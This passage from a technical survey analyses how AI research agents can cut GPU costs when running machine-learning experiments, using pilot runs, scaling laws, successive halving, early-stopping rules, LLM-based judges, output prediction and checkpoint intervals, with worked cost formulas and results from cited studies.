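| 5 minutes | 78.5% | 23 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 82.8% | 7.6 hours |
| 4 hours | 84.0% | 233 hours |

Five minutes of pilot runs is worthwhile for almost any serious training run. Half an hour is barely worthwhile for an eight-hour run, and four hours would be worthwhile only if the full run took more than a week. The gain from extending the pilots from 30 minutes to four hours is about the size of the standard error for 1,000 pairs, so it may not be real.

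Accuracy in ordinary use would probably be a little lower. Foster and colleagues removed pairs with nearly equal scores, which are the hardest to judge. They also counted a program as better if its best descendant scored higher. The earlier agents had put more effort into programs that scored well early, so this definition favours programs that look good in a short test.

No candidate fits into five minutes unchanged, so the agent has to simplify it. Foster and colleagues searched the pilots' code for keywords and compared the accuracy of pilots with and without each simplification:

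- Training on all the data gave noticeably more reliable choices than training on a subsample.
- Cross-validation, in which a program trains several times and holds out a different part of the data each time, did not consistently improve on a single split, because the extra runs often hit the time limit.
- Training a single model instead of an ensemble, training for fewer epochs (passes through the data) and using smaller batches went along with better choices.
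- Removing the learning-rate schedule or simplifying the data augmentation, which creates altered copies of training examples, went along with much worse choices.

The last result makes sense if the candidates differ mainly in such details. A pilot can't compare two programs' schedules if it removes the schedule from both. The evidence is only correlational, since the agent may simplify hard tasks more, and the prompt had already suggested some of the shortcuts.

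The agent also tended to stop early and leave much of its five minutes unused, as the Opus research agents did with most of their token budgets. Foster and colleagues therefore told it that it had 45 minutes. They also had a second model read each result and either propose the next pilot or end testing. Accuracy fell when they removed either measure, and it fell significantly when the pilots had to run on a CPU.

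A more demanding test put the pilots inside a complete research agent. The agent worked on 20 text and tabular tasks from AIRS-Bench, a collection of problems from recent machine-learning papers, with 24 hours on one H200 and ten seeds per task. At each step it wrote 15 candidates and executed one. Scores ran from 0 for the worst agent result to 1 for the best published result. The agent averaged 0.684 when it picked the candidate at random and 0.729 when it used five-minute pilots, whose GPU time counted towards the 24 hours. An agent that could run every candidate without using up any of its GPU time, and keep the one with the best validation score, reached 0.748, so pilots achieved about 70% of the possible gain over random choice.

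The advantage of pilots over reading alone is less certain. A version that chose by reading the code and earlier results, without pilots, averaged 0.711. Both versions beat the random chooser on about 59% of randomly drawn pairs of runs, with 95% confidence intervals that only just excluded 50%. The version with pilots started more slowly because the pilots used GPU time, and it took 15.5 hours to match the random chooser's final score, compared with 14.9 hours for the reading-only version. Both versions used Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open-weight model, so the accuracies measured with GPT-5 may not apply.

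### Calibrating the pilot during the project

ArchPilot (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), another system from Meta, adjusts how much it relies on its pilot runs as it goes. It had 2.5 GPU-hours on an A100 for each of the 75 MLE-bench competitions, not counting the language model's time. Each pilot trains a candidate for one epoch on 10% of the data and then gives it three scores: one on ordinary validation data, one with random noise added to the inputs, and one with some input features hidden. ArchPilot uses a weighted average of these scores to choose which candidates to develop further.

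After five full runs, the system compares their real results with their pilot scores and refits the weights, giving more weight to scores that predicted the results well. It then re-ranks all earlier candidates. A score that ever failed to compute gets a weight of zero, but the system doesn't count the candidate as broken, because the fault may lie in the code that the pilot added. This lowers f. The system stops using pilots when too many candidates are buggy or when less than two hours remain.

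| System | Valid submissions | Above the human median | Medals | Average rank (0 is best) | Rank on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 78.7% | 24.0% | 17.3% | 0.695 | 0.744 |
| ML-Master | 86.7% | 26.7% | 17.3% | 0.654 | 0.726 |
| ArchPilot | 89.3% | 29.3% | 18.7% | 0.615 | 0.650 |

All three used GPT-4.1 under the same limit. AIDE and ML-Master evaluate candidates mainly with full training runs. ArchPilot's lead in medals is one competition out of 75, which could easily be luck. Its improvement in average rank is larger and, as the cost formula predicts, is greatest on the hard tasks, where a full run takes longest.

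The refitting probably had little to do with that result. Five full runs fit into 2.5 GPU-hours only if each takes less than half an hour, so on slow tasks the system would rarely have collected enough results to adjust its weights. The comparison also can't show how much of the gain came from the pilots, because the systems differ in other ways too.

### From a small model to a large one

Agents on Kaggle tasks use pilots to predict runs perhaps ten or a hundred times larger, while developers of large language models want to predict runs thousands of times larger. The developers' main tool is the scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as training grows. A common form is L = E + A/C^α, where L is the loss, C is the computation used, E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and α depend on the method.

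Under this formula, the ranking of two methods can change with size. Suppose both have the same E, the first has A = 1 and α = 0.20, and the second has A = 1.2 and α = 0.25. At C = 1, the second method's removable loss is 20% higher, but it falls faster and drops below the first's at C = 1.2^(1/0.05), or about 38 times the computation. A pilot at C = 1 alone would favor the wrong method for any run larger than that. A second pilot at C = 4 would show the gap narrowing to 12%, which is why it helps to test at several sizes.

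Early research on scaling laws was discouraging for small pilot runs. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a model's parameters should grow much faster than its training data, but in 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to choices that matter most for small models, such as how long to warm up the learning rate and how carefully to tune it at each size.

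Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor tuning also explains why researchers distrust small runs. They fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, at each model size, they found no usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. A model of 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU, so searching 256 combinations at that size costs less than $1,152 at Nebius's price.

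Small models need this much tuning because few settings suit them. Lourie and colleagues picked settings at random and found that 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include a good setting 28% of the time for the small model and 73% of the time for the larger one. The small model would need 16 tries to reach 73%. An agent that tests a new architecture in a small pilot with a few settings, against a baseline that others have tuned for years, will often reject a good idea, which is one way f can become large.

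### Carrying the settings over

Finding the best settings on a small model helps only if they also suit the large one. The obvious way to transfer them is to multiply each by the ratio of the large model's default to the small model's. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee a better large model, because it works only if the defaults were chosen in the right proportion.

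Yang and colleagues introduced the maximal update parametrization, or μP, in 2021. It scales each layer's starting weights and learning rate with the model's width, the number of values each layer passes on, so that the best learning rate stays about the same across widths. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) tunes a model of width 48, reuses its learning rate at larger widths, and multiplies the batch size by the square root of the width ratio. A model of width 768 is 16 times as wide, so it gets a batch four times as large. One run with these settings then replaces a whole search at the target size.

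Lourie and colleagues suggest that many transfer methods work reasonably well simply because large models are less sensitive to their settings. If so, an agent should use most of its tuning budget on small models, where runs take little compute and the settings matter most.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

To test their approach, Lourie and colleagues revisited whether a language model's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, should go before or after each main block. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle this question. The original design, post-norm, put the layers after the block, but pre-norm, which puts them before it, is now standard. Lourie and colleagues trained 1,151 post-norm and 384 pre-norm models at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. One run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or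 65,536 at 4 million, so the whole study used about as much compute as five runs at a billion.

Lourie and colleagues found that pre-norm was easier to tune and improved faster than post-norm over the sizes they tested. When they extrapolated further, the result depended on whether the two designs shared the same minimum loss, E. Pre-norm stayed ahead if they did, but post-norm eventually overtook it if each could have its own. Small runs barely constrain E, and separate fits to 128 runs at each of four small sizes gave widely different values. The researchers therefore trust the comparison near the sizes they measured and advise against picking whichever method has the lowest extrapolated loss.

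Their method works for changes to the model but not to the data. Models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their design. When the data differ, a lower loss no longer means a better model, so an agent choosing training data, as Athanor's agents did, has to compare scores on actual tasks.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how well small models predict which training dataset will work better for a larger one. They trained 1,050 models on 25 versions of training data, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with up to three seeds each. Ranking the datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models picked the better dataset at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. Each small run used about 2% of the computation of a large one, so comparing two datasets this way takes about 0.05 of a full run instead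 of two full runs.

Magnusson and colleagues fitted eight kinds of scaling law to several model sizes, and none gave better decisions than ranking at a single size for the same computation. The trends for different datasets did often cross, and *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) cites such reversals as a reason to use several sizes. But single-size ranking had an 80% success rate, which limits how many crossings could have mattered, and some of the apparent ones are noise. Two runs of a billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed could differ by several points, since the standard deviation for some datasets reached 2 percentage points on most tasks.

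The benchmark matters as much as the size of the pilot. Tiny models ranked the datasets well on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models themselves ranked the datasets better than chance. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), models score no better than chance on some benchmarks until they have been trained a great deal, so small models can't separate good methods from bad ones there.

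A finer measure can make small pilot runs more predictive. Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer instead of their share of correct answers. The accuracy of choices based on these scores rose from near chance to 80% on two coding benchmarks that had been too hard for the small models, but it did not rise on two mathematics benchmarks. With this measure, several benchmarks became more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the full run's computation.

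The experiments to check the predictions took about 820,000 H100-hours, or $3.7 million at Nebius' price, because they had to include the large runs as well as the small ones.

### A laboratory's series of test runs

Companies that train very large models have built such series into their routine. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), by the Ling Team at Inclusion AI, describes a procedure the team calls a wind tunnel. To test a proposed change, the team trains five models of 500 million to 8 billion parameters and compares their losses with those of a baseline series. Formulas from nearly a thousand earlier experiments set the learning rate, batch size and amount of data for each model size, so individual tests need no tuning. The team then applied the findings to Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, at about 100 times the computation of the test runs.

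The five runs together used 35% as much compute as the team's previous method, which trained a single 16-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, and less than 1% as much as a full training run. By the cost formula, a pilot that small saves more compute than it uses if s exceeds f by at least two percentage points and no more than half of the proposed changes are good. The series also shows whether a change helps more or less as the model grows, which a single run can't show.

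The Ling Team says it can predict the final loss to within 0.01. That is twice the 0.005 improvement an agent must detect in the nine-optimizer task, although part of the error should cancel when the same method predicts both the baseline and the change. The team doesn't report how often changes that passed the wind tunnel later failed, or how often rejected changes would have worked. To measure the second rate, it would have had to train trillion-parameter models with the rejected changes.

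## When can a run be stopped early or skipped?

Unlike a pilot, early stopping uses evidence from the first part of the full run, so nothing is wasted if the run continues. The agent needs a rule for deciding from partial results which runs are worth continuing.

### Successive halving

Successive halving starts many runs and drops the worst of them at fixed points. Suppose an agent wants to try 27 settings, and a full run lasts 27 epochs. It trains all 27 settings for one epoch, then continues the best nine to epoch three, the best three to epoch nine, and the best one to epoch 27. (Despite the name, this version keeps a third each time.) If the survivors resume where they paused, the four rounds take 27, 18, 18 and 18 epochs, or 81 in total, compared with 729 for training every setting to the end. If a full run takes eight hours, this method cuts the bill from $972 to $108 at Nebius' price.

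The same 81 epochs would be enough for three complete runs. In the smallest models that Lourie and colleagues tuned, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss. Three random settings would include a good one 22% of the time, and 27 would include one 89% of the time. Successive halving therefore has a much better chance of finding a good setting, as long as it doesn't drop that setting.

Successive halving can drop the better setting when learning curves cross. Suppose that after t epochs, setting A has a loss of 2.0 + 1.0/t and setting B has a loss of 1.9 + 1.4/t. A has the lower loss after one epoch (3.00 versus 3.30) and after three (2.33 versus 2.37). B catches up at epoch four and finishes with a loss of 1.95, versus 2.04 for A. If successive halving compares the two after one and three epochs, it may drop B at either point.

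Hyperband (Li et al., 2018) guards against this by running successive halving several times with different starting points. For a 27-epoch run, it works as follows.

| Settings started | First comparison | Settings kept | Epochs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | after 1 epoch | 9, then 3, then 1 | 81 |
| 12 | after 3 epochs | 4, then 1 | 78 |
| 6 | after 9 epochs | 2 | 90 |
| 4 | none | all 4 | 108 |

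Setting B would not lose to A in the last two rows, because it already leads by epoch nine. But this protection requires Hyperband to use 357 epochs, more than four times as many as the first row alone, while trying only 22 more settings.

Successive halving also leaves GPUs idle. On four GPUs, the first round takes seven epochs of wall-clock time and the next two take six each. The last run then takes 18 epochs while three GPUs sit idle. The agent ties up 148 GPU-epochs to do 81 epochs of training. ASHA, an asynchronous version that Liam Li and colleagues published in 2020, doesn't use rounds. Whenever a GPU becomes free, ASHA looks for a setting in the top third of the results so far at its level and trains it further. If there is none, it starts a new setting. Some of its early choices are mistakes, because a setting can be the best of the first three results without being among the best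 nine of 27.

Noise affects all three methods. If 27 settings were equally good and their scores varied by chance with standard deviation σ, the best score would be about 2σ better than the average. With the σ of 0.005 from the earlier example, that is 0.010, twice the improvement that the nine-optimizer task requires. An agent should therefore rerun the best setting with new seeds before it reports a gain.

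### Forecasting the end of a run

Successive halving looks only at how good each run is so far. A forecast also uses the shape of the curve, so it could in principle show that B will overtake A. Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, added such a forecast to Karpathy's five-minute loop. Every 30 seconds, a program fits the curve

L(t) = a·t^(−b) + c

to the losses so far and extends it to the five-minute mark. It compares the forecast with a threshold, which is the best score on record plus α times the standard deviation of past final scores. The user chooses α. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode a byte of new text, so lower is better.

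If the forecast is above the threshold, a sequential probability ratio test begins. After each reading, it updates how much more likely the readings would be for a bad run than for a good one, and it ends the run when that ratio passes a limit. The limit depends on how often the user is willing to stop a good run by mistake. At the default setting of 0.05, the formula that Jain and colleagues use gives at most a 5.3% chance (0.05/0.95) of this mistake.

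The margin matters because forecasts are imprecise. Suppose the best score so far is 2.68, past scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.04. A new run would finish at 2.67 and set a record. With no margin, its forecast at any single check would have a 40% chance of being above the threshold. The chance falls to 16% with α = 1 and 4% with α = 2, but a wider margin also lets more bad runs continue.

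A margin can't correct a forecast that is wrong in the same direction every time. When a run lowers its learning rate near the end, the loss drops faster than the earlier curve suggests, so a power law fitted halfway through predicts too high a final loss. Comparing the run with the best earlier run at the same step avoids this problem if both use the same learning-rate schedule. But an agent that edits the training code can change the schedule, which makes both the forecast and the comparison unreliable.

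Jain and colleagues report that their program stopped 54.3% of runs, after 37.6% of the allowed time on average, and that the loop completed 1.35 times as many experiments per hour, but stopping that many runs at that point would allow about 1.5 times as many. The experiment counts show a smaller gain than either figure. The agent ran 101 experiments in about eight hours, compared with 88 and 93 for two methods without the stopper. Over a week it ran 2,147, or 12.8 an hour, while five-minute runs without stopping would allow 12. Jain and colleagues also did not let the stopped runs finish, so they never checked their calculated 5.3% limit on wrongly stopped runs.

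### What a wrong stop costs

The share of runs that a rule stops doesn't show whether the rule is any good. The cost formula for pilots can be adapted to find out. A full run again costs c and a share p of candidates is good, but now the agent checks each run once, after a fraction a of its length. The rule stops bad runs with probability s and good runs with probability f. It therefore stops a share q = pf + (1 − p)s of all runs and saves the remaining 1 − a of each. The average cost per success is

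c[1 − (1 − a)q] / [p(1 − f)].

Without early stopping, the expected cost per successful run is c/p. The stopping rule lowers this cost only if (1 − a)q > f, meaning that the share of GPU time saved exceeds the share of good runs lost. The table assumes p = 0.3, a $36 run, and a check 30% of the way through.

| Rule | Bad runs stopped | Good runs stopped | All runs stopped | GPU time saved | Cost per success |
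|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | $120 |
| Accurate | 80% | 10% | 59% | 41% | $78 |
| Inaccurate | 60% | 40% | 54% | 38% | $124 |

The two rules stop nearly the same share of runs and save nearly the same amount of GPU time, but each success takes more compute with the inaccurate one. To tell the rules apart, researchers have to finish some runs that would have been stopped and count how many were good.

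### Checking before all the seeds are in

An agent that repeats an experiment with new seeds can also skip the remaining runs if the first few seem to settle the result. The 16 runs in the earlier example, eight for each optimizer, cost about $100, so it is tempting to check the results after each pair.

Each additional test raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't there. Suppose the two optimizers are equally good and the agent tests for a difference at the 5% level. If it tests once, at the end, it will find a false difference 5% of the time. If it tests after each of the eight pairs and stops at the first significant result, it will find one about 17% of the time. With unlimited pairs, it would eventually find one, because the measured gap keeps fluctuating and will reach significance at some point.

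The agent can check results early without raising the overall error rate if it fixes the number of looks in advance and requires stronger evidence at each one. For two equally spaced looks, the gap must be at least 2.18 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to keep that rate at 5%. If the agent looks after four pairs and again after eight, and the new optimizer is better by 0.010, it can stop at the first look 74% of the time and save eight runs, or about $51. If the improvement is only 0.005, that falls to 22%. The stricter limit also makes the agent slightly more likely to miss a small improvement at the final look.

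This correction is needed only for looks that can end in adopting the new optimizer. Looking early only to drop weak candidates cannot create a false improvement, although it may drop a good candidate. Planned looks roughly halve the number of runs needed in ComputeWise's three-optimizer task.

### A language model as the judge

An agent can also decide whether to stop a run by looking at its training curves. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes an Amazon system that searches for good ways to train a small language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. The system builds a tree of training phases. In each phase, a language model studies the metrics of an earlier run and proposes new settings, and training continues from one of that run's checkpoints or starts again. Every 15 minutes during training, another model call compares plots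 of the current run with those of the best completed strategy and decides whether to continue. Both roles used Claude Opus 4.5.

Across tasks in chemistry, biomedical questions, music theory and general science, the stopper ended 62.1% of runs early. Fang and colleagues estimate that this reduced GPU use by 40–60% compared with running everything to the end. The top of that range is hard to reach. If all runs had the same planned length, a 60% saving would require stopping those runs after an average of about 3% of their training. A 40% saving would require stopping them after about 36%, which is more plausible. The saving would also be larger if the stopped runs had longer planned lengths than average.

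Fang and colleagues measured the effect directly on the music task by repeating the search without the stopper. The final score was 82.8%, compared with 82.2% with the stopper, and the search used its compute only 0.29 times as efficiently. If that ratio is read as GPU time, the stopper saved 71%, which is more than the estimate and more than stopping 62.1% of equally long runs could save. A search without a stopper also takes a different path, so its runs may have been longer for other reasons. Each score comes from a single search and 500 test questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a small loss in quality could easily go undetected.

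The search-level comparison also can't show how many of the stopped runs would have won. A run that falls behind the leader can still be a good place to continue from. On the same music task, the second phase of the best strategy lowered the validation score from 70.0% to 67.2%. The next phase resumed from its checkpoint with looser settings and reached 83.0%, and the phase after that reached 87.0%. A rule that dropped every branch whose score fell would have discarded this strategy.

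The judge's tokens cost $48 across all four searches. Each search used between 4,159 and 10,013 GPU-hours, so the language models added less than half a cent per GPU-hour. When Fang and colleagues had Claude Code plan, monitor and stop runs by itself, the tokens cost $3,545, or at least 90 cents per GPU-hour, because it reread its whole conversation at every decision. Whether frequent checks are affordable therefore depends heavily on how the system presents the curves to the model.

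It is still unclear whether a language model judges which runs to stop better than a fixed rule does. Fang and colleagues compared their system with random search and grid search, which trained every setting to the end. ASHA, a fixed rule, would have stopped many of those runs early, so some of their system's advantage may come from early stopping itself rather than from the language model's judgment.

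### Ending the whole search

An agent's entire session may also be worth stopping early, since later experiments tend to gain less. Brilliantov and colleagues tracked the best solution so far in 24-hour sessions on 30 MLE-bench competitions. With all four harnesses they plotted, quality rose quickly and then levelled off after about five to ten hours, with later gains coming mostly as occasional jumps. They priced 24 hours on an A100 at $24 to $85, so ending a session at hour ten would save $14 to $50.

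AiScientist, a harness that runs a single conversation and keeps its notes in files, lagged behind the other harnesses for most of the session, then caught up quickly in the final four hours. A rule that ended sessions after several hours without progress might have stopped it too early.

A plateau also depends on how much time the agent expects to have. In a separate test, Brilliantov and colleagues gave the same agent different time limits and found that its results after the same number of hours varied considerably. The agent seems to explore for longer when it has more time, much as a training program lowers its learning rate only near the end. Stopping a 24-hour session at hour ten can therefore give different results from setting a ten-hour limit.

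They also gave the agent eight optional instruction files, one of which covered recognising when recent attempts had stopped improving and switching to a different approach. The agent averaged the 58.1st percentile with the files and the 58.8th without them, a difference well within the noise. The agent could do without its background-job tools, which included one for cancelling a running job. But an agent can still write a time limit or a stopping rule into its own training script, so this result is weak evidence about the value of stopping runs.

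### Predicting the output instead of running the program

The largest saving comes from not starting a run. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the result of running a machine-learning program. The model reads the program, the installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. It then writes the type of error, if any, followed by the terminal output, the validation score, and whether the program produces a submission file. The training data were 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 MLE-bench competitions, with the real output of each. Of those programs, 52% had crashed and 7% had run out of time.

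On 1,700 new programs for the same competitions, MLE-World's predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, according to a language model that compared them. The best of the larger models, which had no training on these programs, matched 41.1%. MLE-World also correctly identified the type of error, or that there was none, 86.4% of the time. Its predicted validation score was within 5% of the real one 78.1% of the time, but guessing the typical score for each competition was already right 55.2% of the time.

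The model was most accurate about what is visible in the code, and it recognised every syntax error in the test programs. For programs that ran out of time, it matched the output only 46.1% of the time, because it had to guess the running time from the model size, the number of epochs and the amount of data. These runs would be the most useful to skip, since a program that unexpectedly runs out of time uses its whole time allowance.

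Ko and colleagues then put the model inside AIDE, the agent that builds a tree of programs. At each step, the agent writes or revises four candidates and uses the predicted outputs to choose one. It runs the chosen program only if the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its predicted error type, is low. Otherwise, the agent takes the predicted output as the result and continues.

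The thresholds depend on the consequences of a mistake. A program that crashes usually does so within seconds, so the agent runs many of the predicted failures and gets the real error message. A program that works trains to completion, so the agent skips it more readily, at a confidence of 0.50 or more. The agent never runs a program predicted to run out of time, and it always runs one whose predicted score would be a new best.

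The table compares five ways of choosing the program at each step, with and without this confidence check. Every search had 12 hours, and each row is an average over 17 competitions with three seeds each. Plain AIDE, which runs every program, reached the 45.4th percentile of human entrants with 9.9 hours of execution.

| How the agent chooses | Percentile, always runs the choice | Percentile, runs it only if unsure | Execution hours, always | Execution hours, only if unsure |
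|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revises one candidate repeatedly | 51.3 | 55.4 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Compares candidates in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Combines ideas into a new program | 47.5 | 52.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Takes the best predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| Best score plus a bonus for uncertainty | 52.1 | 51.1 | 8.9 | 6.2 |

Skipping runs saved 30–40% of execution time in every row. Four of the five scores rose, and the fifth fell by 0.9 points with a standard error of 2.4. Only the increase for combined programs is clearly larger than its standard error, so the evidence for no clear loss is stronger than the evidence for a gain. In an eight-hour test, choosing which runs to skip by checking confidence used 19% less execution time than skipping at random, with a similar final score, so part of the saving came from choosing the right runs to skip.

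The comparison with plain AIDE favours MLE-World because its model had learned from roughly half a million earlier runs on the same competitions. Ko and colleagues did not test AIDE with access to those records. Training the model took eight H200 GPUs 42.7 hours, or 342 GPU-hours. Even a team that already had the records would need more than 100 searches to recover that time, at a saving of about three hours per search.

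Ko and colleagues cite two earlier ways of judging programs before running them. ForeAgent, by Zheng and colleagues (2026), compares candidates in pairs and uses its confidence in the comparison when selecting one to execute. KompeteAI, by Kulibaba and colleagues (2025), predicts a model's performance to reduce execution. Neither predicts an error message that an agent could use for repairs. To test whether predicted output helps, Ko and colleagues took 150 unfinished searches and let the agent choose the next program with and without it. For pairwise comparison, the average percentile was 15.4 with predicted output and 13.0 with the code alone; for combined programs, it was 20.6 and 14.0. Foster and colleagues' preference models instead get their extra evidence from short pilot runs, which use GPU time but give real results.

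### How a wrong prediction misleads a search

A wrong prediction can affect more than one decision because the agent builds on it. If the model predicts a crash in a working program, the agent tries to repair an error that doesn't exist and may break the program. If it predicts that a broken program will work, later versions contain the same bug. The chance of an error also grows when the agent skips several runs in a row. At 90% accuracy, five independent predictions are all correct only 59% of the time.

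The model's underestimates are harder to catch than its overestimates. The agent runs every predicted new best before adopting it, so it soon discovers an overestimate, and final submissions depend only on real scores. But the agent may drop an underestimated program without running it, in which case it never discovers the mistake. The same applies to a program that the model wrongly predicts will run out of time.

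The uncertainty bonus in the last row of the table is meant to rescue some of these programs. It raises a candidate's rank when the model's prediction is uncertain, so a program with a slightly lower predicted score can still get a real run. In a separate test that changed only this bonus, the average percentile was 45.4 with it and 38.6 without it. The bonus helps only when the model's wrong predictions are also uncertain, because a program underestimated with high confidence gets almost no bonus.

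An agent can treat a prediction as a pilot that uses almost no GPU time. By the formula for pilots, even a weak predictor lowers the compute per success if it rejects bad candidates more often than good ones and the agent has plenty of candidates.

Accuracy also depends on how familiar the task is. On three competitions that Ko and colleagues left out of training, the predicted output matched the real one 53.3% of the time, compared with 77.9% on familiar ones. That was still better than the best of the larger models, which reached 42.1%. An agent working on a new research question is closer to the unfamiliar case, and it doesn't have half a million earlier runs to learn from.

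## How much of a failed run has to be repeated?

Stopping rules and predictions save GPU time on runs that aren't worth finishing. When a worthwhile run fails, the compute and time needed to retry it depend on how much of the earlier work the agent can keep.

Suppose a project takes six hours to prepare its data, 100 hours to train a model and two hours to evaluate it, and the training program saves a checkpoint every five hours. The table shows how much work the agent has to repeat after four kinds of failure.

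| What went wrong | When the agent notices | Hours repeated from zero | Hours repeated with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash 63 hours into training | At once | 69 | 3 |
| Bug in the evaluation code | At the end | 108 | 2 |
| Faulty chip corrupts the model 63 hours into training | At the end | 108 | 42 |
| Data preparation mismatched the labels | At the end | 108 | 108 |

The agent can reuse a finished stage as long as neither its code nor its inputs have changed. If it fixes the data preparation but trains on the old files by mistake, it creates a new silent bug. Reuse is one reason LinkedIn's agents finished later repairs much faster than their first iteration. A training checkpoint must include the optimizer's internal values and the position in the learning-rate schedule as well as the model's weights, or the resumed run will differ from the original.

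### How often to check

An agent has to check that a checkpoint is good before returning to it, and checking takes time. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the best interval between checks for a chain of n steps, each of which goes wrong with probability e. After every k steps, the agent runs a check that takes as long as v steps. If the check fails, the agent returns to the last good state and repeats those k steps.

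One attempt at a segment costs k + v and succeeds only if all k steps were right, which has probability (1 − e)^k. The agent therefore needs 1/(1 − e)^k attempts on average. With n/k segments, the expected cost is

(n/k)(k + v)(1 − e)^(−k).

When e is small, the work per step is roughly 1 + v/k + ek. Here v/k is the work spent on checking, which falls as checks become less frequent, and ek is the repeated work, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at k = √(v/e).

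For a 100-hour training run with a 2% chance of a fault in each hour and a check that takes half an hour, the rule gives an interval of √(0.5/0.02) = 5 hours between checks.

| Hours between checks | Chance that a segment passes | Average attempts per segment | Expected total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.02 | 153 |
| 2 | 96% | 1.04 | 130 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.11 | 122 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.22 | 129 |
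| 25 | 60% | 1.66 | 169 |
| 100 (only at the end) | 13% | 7.54 | 758 |

On one H100 at Nebius' price, the run costs $549 with checks every five hours and $3,411 with a single check at the end. The second figure is so high because the fault is silent, and the agent pays for the full 100 hours before detecting it. If every fault crashed the program immediately and the agent restarted from zero, the run would take 327 hours on average.

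A rough estimate of e is enough for the agent. If the estimate is off by a factor of four, the interval is off by a factor of two, and the run takes only about 4–6% longer than at the best interval.

The formula comes from a rule for saving the state of long computer jobs, which J. W. Young published in 1974 and J. T. Daly refined in 2006. Young's interval is √(2 × save time × average time between failures). *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation and shows that maximising the share of time the machine is available leads to nearly the same interval. Young's rule has the factor of two because a crash stops the job immediately and wastes half a segment on average, whereas a silent fault wastes the whole segment because the job runs on until the next check. If the faults in the 100-hour run were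 crashes and a save took half an hour, Young's rule would put the saves about seven hours apart.

Both rules assume that the whole job restarts from the last checkpoint. Some programs split their work into tasks and repeat only those that a failure affected. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) describes such a system and leaves open whether the Young and Daly rule still applies to it.

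### A test on arithmetic chains

Zhao and colleagues tested their formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations. At each step, the model multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. It made a mistake in 4.9% of steps during calibration. A program checked the result at the end of each segment and was always right. The researchers counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 model calls.

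The formula correctly predicted that the best interval between checks would rise from 4 to 8 to 16 steps as each check took more calls. When each check took one call and ran every four steps, it predicted 24.4 calls per chain, and the measured number was 24.2. The match for the checks that took the most calls is weaker evidence, because the formula predicts almost the same total (about 72 calls) for intervals of 8 and 16 steps.

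In a second test, the researchers fixed a rule for choosing between checking strategies, then ran 100 new chains per strategy. The rule selected checking every four steps and returning to the last good state after an error. This was the cheapest strategy that met the reliability target, and 99 of its 100 chains ended correctly, compared with 51 of 100 in a separate set of chains without checks.

These were arithmetic chains, not training runs. The model got a fresh chance at every repeated step, and the check never made a mistake. Even so, the error rate, which the formula assumes is constant, varied sharply along the chain. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the rate stays within a range, the expected total work lies between the formula's values for the two ends of that range. If the chance of a fault in the 100-hour run varied between 1% and 4% an hour, the expected time with a check every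 five hours would be between 116 and 135 hours.

### Interruptions in large training runs

Hardware faults fit the formula's assumptions best, because they occur more or less at random and a rerun on working hardware usually succeeds. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives records from the training of Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters, between August and December 2025. The cluster had 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, with 480 training the model at any time. The run stopped abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, or once every 56 hours, which is close to the 2% an hour in the worked example. Operators caused some of these stops on purpose.

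Larger jobs stop more often because any one of their GPUs can halt the rest. Meta's Llama 3 training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), hardware caused 78% of them, and training still ran more than 90% of the time. *PHOENIX* (2026), citing Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for about 100,000 GPUs.

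| Training job | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | 480 | 56 hours | 27,000 |
| Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Meta's largest scale | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

The last column is similar in all three rows, although the jobs differ in size by a factor of 200. At these rates, a two-day run on 32 GPUs has a 3–6% chance of an interruption, and an eight-hour run on one GPU has a one-in-several-thousand chance. Most experiments that agents run today are too small for hardware faults to matter much, and the few failures in the Athanor campaign came mostly from the agents' own code.

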